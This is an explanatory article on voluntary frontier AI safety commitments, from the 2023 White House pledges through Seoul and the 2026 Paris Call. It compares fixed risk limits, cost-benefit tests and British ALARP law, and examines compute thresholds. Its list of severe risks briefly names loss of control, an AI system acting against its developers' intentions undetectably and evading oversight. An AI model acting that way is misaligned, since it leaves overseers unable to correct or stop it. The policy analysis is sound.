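# Frontier AI safety commitments and proportionate mitigation

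## What AI companies have promised

Frontier AI safety commitments are voluntary public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. The companies promise to assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, to apply stronger protections the more dangerous it looks, and to hold it back if no protection is good enough. The most widely adopted set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the Seoul summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted in May 2024. These promises have no legal force of their own, but they set the pattern for the safety frameworks that companies now publish. Each framework is a company's policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them.

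The principle behind the promises is proportionate mitigation, which means that protective measures should get stronger as the assessed risk rises. A company that follows it would not heavily restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one with only light restrictions. Whether the companies have actually promised this depends on the wording of a few short paragraphs.

### Capabilities, risks and mitigations

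A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing models. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and translating contracts, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. Familiar examples include models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series. The definition is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear, even though its abilities haven't changed.

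Severe risks are risks of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. Four of them recur in the companies' policies:

- Biological and chemical weapons. A model might guide someone without training through work that used to require an expert.
- Cyberattacks. A model might find and exploit software flaws faster and more cheaply than skilled people can, including flaws in hospitals, banks or power grids.
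- Loss of control. An AI system might act against its developers' intentions in ways that they cannot detect, correct or stop.
- Automated AI research. Models that do the work of AI researchers harm nobody directly, but they could speed up progress until new abilities arrive faster than anyone can test them or build protections.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, ministers from 27 nations and the EU gave two examples of severe risk, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*: AI helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and AI's ability to evade human oversight.

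The commitments distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. A capability is something a model can do, such as guiding an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that could follow, which also depends on who can use the model, what they want, and how much they could do without it. If five vetted researchers use the model on an isolated computer, the risk of an attack is small. If the developer publishes the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the risk is far larger even though the capability is the same.

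A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk. The developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its conversations with a classifier (a second program that flags dangerous ones), guard the weights against theft, or delay the release. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. Most of these measures leave the capability in place. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a virus may still contain the knowledge, and a user who gets past the refusal can obtain it.

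### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These are separate from the White House Accord of 2026. The companies undertook to:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with both their own staff and outsiders;
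- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks that AI poses to society;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

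Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024.

The list contains good practices but no conditions for releasing a model. A company could test a model, find that it helps with bioweapons, report this, release the model anyway, and arguably still have kept all eight commitments.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and matched each level of ability with security and release measures. Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2. Level 3 would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised that if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, it would pause training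 more powerful models until the measures caught up. It has rewritten the policy several times since.

The British government wanted other developers to publish something comparable. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which it issued on 27 October 2023, encouraged frontier companies to publish details of their safety policies before the government's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

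The Seoul commitments draw on both the White House commitments and Anthropic's policy. In AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the preamble lists red-teaming, information sharing, protection of weights and the other five White House practices in almost the same words as the original, as "current best practices" that the companies will keep up. The numbered paragraphs that follow use the conditional design of Anthropic's policy.

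### The Seoul commitments, paragraph by paragraph

Under the preamble, each company was also to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, so long as they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model across its whole life. They firmly commit to an assessment before deployment, but to one before or during training only "as appropriate". Companies should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their mitigations work. They should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations, as appropriate.

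Under Paragraph II, each company sets out thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It then checks whether a model has passed any of them and monitors how close the model is. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should set the thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including, as appropriate, the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The thresholds should also be consistent with any relevant international agreement that this government has joined.

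In paragraph III of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies commit to describing how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to a system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased weights.

Under Paragraph IV, a company describes in advance what it will do if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. It continues developing or deploying the model only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

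In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess risk, define thresholds and judge whether mitigations work, and to add mitigations where existing ones prove too weak. They also promise to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards, and to take them into account.

The last three paragraphs are about accountability. In paragraph VI companies promise to adhere to the first five, and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources this requires. In paragraph VII they promise to publish how they are implementing the commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, but should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics,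 civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. Read literally, paragraph VIII allows a company to involve none of these groups, provided it discloses this.

In 2024 there was already some reason to worry about that looseness. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let government testers examine their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

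### One conditional promise

Paragraphs II, III and IV make sense only together. Write *R* for the risk a model would pose without mitigations, *r* for the residual risk once mitigations are in place, and *T* for the threshold. The promise then runs as follows:

1. If *R* is below *T*, the company may proceed.
2. If *R* is at or above *T*, the company looks for mitigations that bring *r* below *T*, and proceeds only once it judges that they do.
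3. If no available mitigation brings *r* below *T*, the company neither develops nor deploys the model.

Paragraph II gives a company something to compare the risk with, and paragraph III means that not every breach of a threshold has to lead to a halt. Without paragraph IV, a company could describe its thresholds in detail and then carry on past them.

This rule implies a form of proportionate mitigation, though the Seoul text does not use the phrase. To bring the risk from *R* to below *T*, mitigations must remove more than the difference between them, which grows with *R*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept only a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. A model that would pose a chance of 2 in 10,000 without safeguards needs its risk cut by slightly more than half, while one that would pose a chance of 1 in 100 needs its risk cut more than a hundredfold.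 If a model's risk is already below the threshold, the rule gives the company no reason to add mitigations.

The company determines almost every quantity in the rule. It chooses *T*, estimates *R*, selects the mitigations and judges whether *r* is low enough. A footnote also lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. The only requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the thresholds.

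The meaning of the promise therefore depends on which kind of threshold a company chooses. With a risk threshold, a company can in principle estimate the residual risk and check it against the limit, though the estimate may be difficult. A capability threshold does not allow this direct comparison. If the threshold is "the model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon", for example, refusal training and classifiers make that help harder to obtain, but the model can still give it and so remains over the threshold. It is then unclear what it means for the residual risk to be "below the threshold", and the company needs a second standard for when its safeguards are good enough. The Seoul text contains no such standard. If a company instead includes its safeguards in the definition of the threshold, each new safeguard may change the threshold. Two companies could therefore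 assess the same model, reach opposite decisions about releasing it, and both claim to have kept their word.

The pledge in paragraph IV covers developing a model as well as deploying it, but a company that sees no need to assess risk before or during training may not learn that a model has reached a threshold until the model already exists. Because approaches "may evolve", a company can also raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross, provided it gives its reasons publicly. Such a change could be justified, for example if better tests showed that the old threshold was too cautious, but the text includes no way to distinguish it from a change made because the threshold had become inconvenient.

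Governments meant to limit some of the companies' discretion. According to Freshfields, ministers at the Seoul summit aimed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due before the French summit in early 2025. Shared thresholds would have made the companies' promises comparable. More than two years after Seoul, the companies still set their own thresholds.

### Who signed and who stayed out

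Sixteen organisations agreed to the commitments in May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

The British government's page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the French summit. The four late joiners were the chipmaker NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts the total at 20.

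Several important developers never signed the Seoul commitments, including Apple, which had accepted the White House commitments, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. China's government also did not join the ministers' statement at the summit. The commitments may have little practical effect on some signatories, because they apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company some way behind the leaders can sign, publish a framework and perhaps never build a model that the commitments cover. Outside groups have since scored how well the signatories keep their promises.

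### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the participants agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyber misuse, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They also agreed to share information and early warnings about serious incidents, and affirmed that everyone in the AI industry bears responsibility according to their role. The declaration also contains commitments for developers alone, who will disclose their models'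 capabilities, limitations and known risks, and set up mechanisms to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

Under the Paris Call, developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but no comparable clause ties mitigations to risk. The shutdown clause is in one respect firmer than anything in the Seoul commitments, since developers commit to having the means to stop a model, but no level of risk obliges them to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted the absence of shared risk limits and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked teeth.

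The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. If an authority wrote a standard that included thresholds, the signatories would already have promised to meet them. For now, this commitment requires only what existing standards require.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories, and remained open for others to join. The list that Government.nl published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list. Its nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI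 and Synthesia, of which only five had signed at Seoul. Google and Meta signed at Seoul but not in Paris. The United States and China did not sign in Paris either, as Stanciuc reported, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are looser still. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose staff contributed.

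Most of the ten principles concern matters far from severe risk, such as fulfilling work, education, the environment and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The closest to the subject of the Seoul commitments is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others are that human accountability must hold where the stakes are ultimate, and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The guidelines mention "potential existential risks" among the unintended consequences that developers must address, according to the Associated Press report *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026). But none of the principles sets a threshold or makes a release conditional on an assessment, so a company could accept them all without learning how much mitigation a given model needs. The Ditchley Foundation states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

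Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes the more concrete "practical implications" beneath the headings, based on Politico's reporting. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. This protects individuals and applies equally whatever a model's assessed risk. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, came closer to the Seoul idea when he welcomed the principles and said that developers must ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress", though he did not specify a threshold.

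It is unclear whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cited the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relayed a contrary report that no firm had formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". Either way, no body checks whether the companies follow the principles, as Thesis9 pointed out.

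## What it means for a mitigation to be proportionate

Signatories of the Paris Call promise to support outside evaluation that is "proportionate to the risk", and Anthropic (2026) believes that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional". The word alone does not specify what must be in proportion to what. A company could interpret it as a requirement to reduce the danger below a set level, to keep adding safeguards until the next one would be absurdly expensive, to add every safeguard whose benefits at least equal its cost, or to avoid burdening users more than necessary. These interpretations can lead to different decisions about the same model.

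### Four rules

Suppose a company has built a model that could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The company is considering a classifier that would block most requests for such help, but would also block some legitimate requests from biologists and cost several million pounds a year to run.

Under a fixed limit, the company must bring the risk below a set level, regardless of what the classifier costs or how beneficial the model is, so it needs to know only the limit and the residual risk. It must not release a model that stays above the limit, even one that would help cure diseases. If the risk is already below the limit, it may release the model without the classifier, even if the classifier would cost almost nothing. Such limits are usually defended on grounds of fairness. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Reducing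 Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that such limits start from every individual's unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Large benefits for some people then cannot justify extreme danger for others.

A plain cost-benefit comparison has no such ceiling. The company installs the classifier if the harm this prevents is worth more than the costs, including the biologists' lost work. It therefore has to estimate how likely an attack is, how many people it would kill, how much the classifier lowers the risk, and what all of this is worth in money. The company may continue a very dangerous activity if the benefits are large enough and no remaining safeguard would be worth its cost. In its *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, the British government favours wider use of standard values for preventing deaths, which it expects to increase protection in some areas and limit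 it where the benefits do not justify the costs.

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", needs the same estimates but favours adopting the safeguard. The company must install the classifier unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a safeguard that costs two or three times what it saves may still be compulsory. Someone has to judge how large a disproportion counts as gross. HSE combines this test with an upper limit on risk, so a dangerous activity may go ahead only if its risk is below the limit and the company has taken every further measure required under the test.

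By contrast, the legal proportionality test limits restrictions. German courts developed it, and the EU's courts adopted it, to review public authorities' restrictions on people's freedom. A restriction must be suitable (it helps to achieve a legitimate aim), necessary (no milder measure would work as well) and not excessive (the burden does not outweigh the aim). Here the test would protect the biologists whose research the classifier delays. A court would ask whether the classifier works, whether an exemption for vetted laboratories would work equally well, and how much research the classifier delays. The test sets no maximum for the danger, so an activity may continue if every effective restriction on it would be excessive. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also contains a principle of proportionality.

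### ALARP in British safety law

Of the four, ALARP has the longest record with dangerous technology, and HSE has written down how it works in unusual detail.

The core idea of proportionate mitigation comes from coal mining law. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage) secure. An owner who breached this duty could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach, according to CASCAIDr's summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and has a defence only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk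 and the risk is insignificant by comparison.

In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE tells its inspectors to presume that a company should take a safety measure unless the company can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The burden of proof therefore lies with whoever creates the danger. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

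The legal basis is weaker than HSE's wording suggests. The trade magazine SHP pointed out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which HSE enforces. HSE has nevertheless kept to its reading. When HSE (2025) announced a review of its guidelines for inspectors, it said it did not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

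That framework divides risks into three regions. The figures are yearly chances of death for one exposed person:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless the risk comes down, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000 | between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 | The activity may continue if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
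| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 1 million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, though the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

These limits concern individuals, but a disaster can kill many people while adding little to the average person's risk. HSE therefore has a separate limit for a single major industrial site. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements and which Parliament discussed. HSE calls all these numbers guidelines and warns that the one for 50 deaths may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. The nuclear document from which the framework grew, now hosted by the nuclear regulator ONR, makes the same point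 about applying one industry's limits to another.

### The price of a safeguard

Within the tolerable region, a company may refuse a measure only if

*C* > *D* × *L* × *V*

where *C* is the yearly cost of the measure, *L* is the expected number of deaths it prevents each year, *V* is the value of preventing one death, and *D* is the disproportion factor. *D* is above 1 and grows with the risk. With *D* = 1 the formula would be a plain cost-benefit comparison. The paper *ALARP—What does it really mean?* treats this gap between the two rules as an apparent conflict in need of resolving, since ALARP can oblige a company to spend far more than the benefit is worth.

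HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost output. The figure values small reductions in risk, not the life of a particular person. When HSE used £1 million in 2001, it explained that this meant an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death.

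There is no official formula for *D*. HSE judges each case separately, but its nuclear inspectors start from factors that HSE presented in 1987 to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

The amount worth spending on a mitigation can be surprisingly small. UKOPA's copy of the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE guidance kept by an association of pipeline operators, gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life would be worth only £8,200, because the explosion will almost certainly never happen. If that value is multiplied by a factor of 10, the owner might have to spend about £82,000.

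In comments on the guidance, UKOPA complained that HSE was becoming averse to large accidents without admitting it. HSE described its framework as neutral about risk, yet *D* rises with the size of the accident, and one of its methods for major hazards weights *N* deaths as *N* to the power of 1.4, so one accident that kills 1,000 people counts almost 16 times as heavily as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. There are good reasons to give large accidents this extra weight, but the pipeline operators were right that doing so is a choice about values and cannot be justified by arithmetic.

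Under the draft checklist, *C* includes only the costs to the company that creates the risk. HSE does not accept a company's inability to afford a measure as a reason to skip it. If a shutdown merely postpones production, the company may count little more than the interest on the delayed income. These conventions would be strict if applied to AI. The honest biologists' lost work would not count. A three-month delay to a release would count mostly as postponed revenue. But if a competitor's model made the new one obsolete in the meantime, the company could argue that the income was lost permanently.

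### When the probability is a guess

A hypothetical danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of one death a year. A measure that halves the chance saves half a life a year on average, which is worth £1 million at £2 million a life. With *D* = 10, the company must take the measure if it costs up to £10 million a year.

Now suppose that the estimate of the probability is wrong by a factor of 100, in either direction:

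| Actual yearly chance | Expected lives saved a year | Most the company must spend a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 | £100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | £10 million |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | £1 billion |

At the bottom of this range the company might owe the cost of one employee, and at the top it would owe more than many companies earn. An error this large is plausible for AI. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from data on thousands of valves, but nobody has a record of pandemics engineered with a chatbot's help from which to estimate a yearly rate. Changing *D* from 2 to 10 makes little difference compared with an error of this size.

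The choice of estimate also determines which of HSE's regions a chemical site would fall in, and so whether it could lawfully operate, yet nobody knows the risk precisely. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. With the middle estimate, the site would be over that limit, and spending £10 million on the measure would only reduce the risk to 1 in 2,000 a year. The original risk would have to fall at least fivefold or the site would have to close. With the lowest estimate, the site would already be under the limit.

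HSE's draft checklist partly answers this. If an input to the calculation could be off by some factor, and the company has not used the extreme value, it cannot make a convincing case for refusing a measure whose cost exceeds the ceiling by less than that factor. In this example, the company would have to take any measure that costs less than £1 billion a year or produce better evidence about the probability.

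Averaging the three probabilities supports the same conclusion. If the company thinks they are equally likely, the average chance of disaster is about 1 in 30 a year, and the ceiling is about £337 million, more than 30 times the ceiling from the middle estimate. Even a 1% weight on the worst case adds £10 million, as much as the entire original ceiling. But that 1% is also a guess, so averaging does not remove the problem.

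HSE seldom relies on such sums. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with established good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, unions and experts. For a new technology without established good practice, a company should follow whatever existing practice applies, then consider what else it could do and adopt it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. That part of ALARP transfers to AI reasonably well, since one can often tell that a safeguard is cheap and useful without knowing the chance of a catastrophe to within a factor of 100. HSE's own role is harder to transfer. When a few employers adopt a high standard, HSE does not treat it as compulsory until it has evaluated the standard and recognised it as good practice. Under the voluntary commitments, nobody has that job for AI, and each company judges for itself what is reasonable.

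The money values are unreliable for the worst outcomes. People's willingness to pay £10 or £20 to remove a tiny risk is a poor guide to the value of avoiding the collapse of a society or a permanent loss of human control over AI. HSE noted that there are no agreed weights for irreversible harms to future generations.

### The case for precaution and the reply

The precautionary principle is meant for this situation. HSE quotes the version that a UN conference adopted in 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent threatened environmental damage that is serious or irreversible. HSE also applies the principle beyond the environment, provided that there is good reason to believe serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and that the uncertainty is too great for anyone to assess the risk with enough confidence in the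 ordinary way.

A sound theoretical explanation of how the harm could come about, tested by peer review where necessary, is a good enough reason to apply the precautionary principle, even without a past disaster. This is important for loss of control, where the argument rests more on theory than on experience. Once the principle applies, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes up for the unknown probability by choosing a credible scenario, from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, and regulating as if it were true. For instance, it might assume that a suspect chemical causes cancer and control it accordingly. The greater the uncertainty, the stricter the measures, especially if the harm could not be undone.

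The best argument for precaution in AI is that some decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company can release a withheld model later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. If the company is likely to learn a lot about the danger in the coming months, waiting has value even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

HSE's own document contains much of the case against precaution. It acknowledges that limits based on worst cases can mean basing decisions on unrealistic scenarios, which causes needless alarm or achieves safety at disproportionate cost. Precautions can also increase some other danger, as when a ban on one solvent leads factories to use a more hazardous one. Delay can do irreversible harm too, because if a model would speed up the search for a drug, patients whom the drug would have saved may die in the meantime. And the UN wording covers only "cost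 effective" measures, so applying it still requires the estimate of costs and benefits that nobody could make.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong mitigations, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what others already pose. British safety law leaves a similar question to the government. In an example from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a railway operator need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. The operator controls its fares but not people's other choices, and weighing the overall effect is a job for ministers. An AI company that weighs its rivals' behaviour in this way is making a kind of decision that HSE leaves to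 ministers, though it can fairly answer that no government has yet taken over that decision.

These objections are strongest against a halt or a ban, which has large downsides and may simply move the activity elsewhere. They are much weaker against a classifier or better security for the weights, because such safeguards rarely drive users to a more dangerous product and a company can relax them if the fear proves unfounded. HSE bans very little. It did ban 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose vapour is so hard to contain that HSE could find no control measure it trusted to work.

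### Which rule the companies follow

The Seoul commitments follow the fixed-limit rule because companies promise to hold back a model whose risk stays above the threshold, with no exception for cost or for the model's benefits. In AGORA's copy of the commitments, the only explicit test of disproportion concerns disclosing commercial secrets.

Like HSE's framework, the Seoul text uses an upper limit on risk, but a signatory below its threshold has no duty to reduce the risk further. A British factory below HSE's limit must still take every reasonably practicable measure to reduce risk. AI companies also choose their own thresholds, whereas ministers answerable to Parliament accepted the risk at Canvey Island. The UK Government's press release announcing the promise worded it more loosely, saying that companies would hold models back if the risks could not be "sufficiently mitigated", which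 could describe any of the four rules.

Anthropic also used to follow a fixed limit. By its own account, its earlier policy committed it to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Since it rewrote the policy in February 2026, its stated aim has been for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs for the world at large. It publishes periodic assessments of its models, called Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. This is a cost-benefit comparison with no disproportion factor in favour of safety.

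Other parts of the July 2026 version follow different rules. Its industry-wide recommendations still resemble a fixed limit expressed in words. Under them, developers of models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It commits more firmly to keeping its protections against such weapons at least as strong as they are now. This is closer to what HSE calls a technology-based criterion, under which a company uses the best available controls whatever the measured risk.

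Anthropic's cost-benefit comparison also differs from ALARP in scope, because it weighs the risks and benefits of the company's models as a whole, while HSE's test applies to each safeguard in turn. A model that speeds up medical research could easily pass Anthropic's test even if the company left out an inexpensive safeguard that would halve the model's risk. Under ALARP, the company would have to install that safeguard or prove that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, however large the model's benefits were.

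## Where thresholds are set

Risk rises gradually, but a company has to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model this month or whether to pay for a stronger classifier. A threshold is a rule the company sets in advance for how high the risk can get before it must strengthen its mitigations.

Setting thresholds before a model exists is appealing largely because nobody yet has a launch date to protect, so people have fewer reasons to convince themselves that the model is safe. The drawback is that a model just below a threshold may get far weaker protection than one just above it, although the two are almost equally dangerous.

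Adding thresholds makes the increase in required safeguards at each one smaller. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. At High, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model, and at Critical it must also do so during development. Google DeepMind's "critical" levels mark the point where severe harm becomes possible, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels for significant risks that may appear earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the aim of its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity".

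Companies and lawmakers draw these lines on three different scales:

| Threshold | What it measures | How easily anyone can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic that went into the model | The developer can estimate it before training; outsiders need the developer's records | Better methods give the same abilities for less arithmetic |
| Capability | What the model can do, or help someone do | Developers need specialised tests and experts to interpret them | The wording is vague, or the tests miss what the model can do |
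| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | Nobody can observe it directly, so someone has to estimate it | The estimate may be wrong by a factor of 100 |

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. An invented model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens of text would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses both numbers, so it knows roughly which side of a line the model will fall on before training starts. Neither of the other scales offers that.

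But compute is an input, so a model trained mostly on poetry can have the same training compute as one trained mostly on virology papers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) therefore recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and choosing mitigations based on other evidence.

Training compute is also becoming a worse filter for deciding which models to regulate. Several rules set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. A rule that covers only models above 10²⁶ would exclude these models, however capable they are.

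Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, because they relied on this threshold alone.

"Most" still allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) interpreted the disclosure as very bad news for rules based on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10²⁶. If he is right, the old threshold still covers the largest models but misses strong models just below it.

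One remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic (June 2026) proposed rules for developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

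David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10²⁵ cutoff could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The financial test in Anthropic's proposal largely addresses this objection because it would exempt start-ups with modest revenue and spending, but it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

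A lower threshold does not stay useful for long either. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many different tests on one scale of ability and estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ therefore offsets about 15 months of progress. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's outputs, to reproduce much of the stronger model's ability with far less compute.

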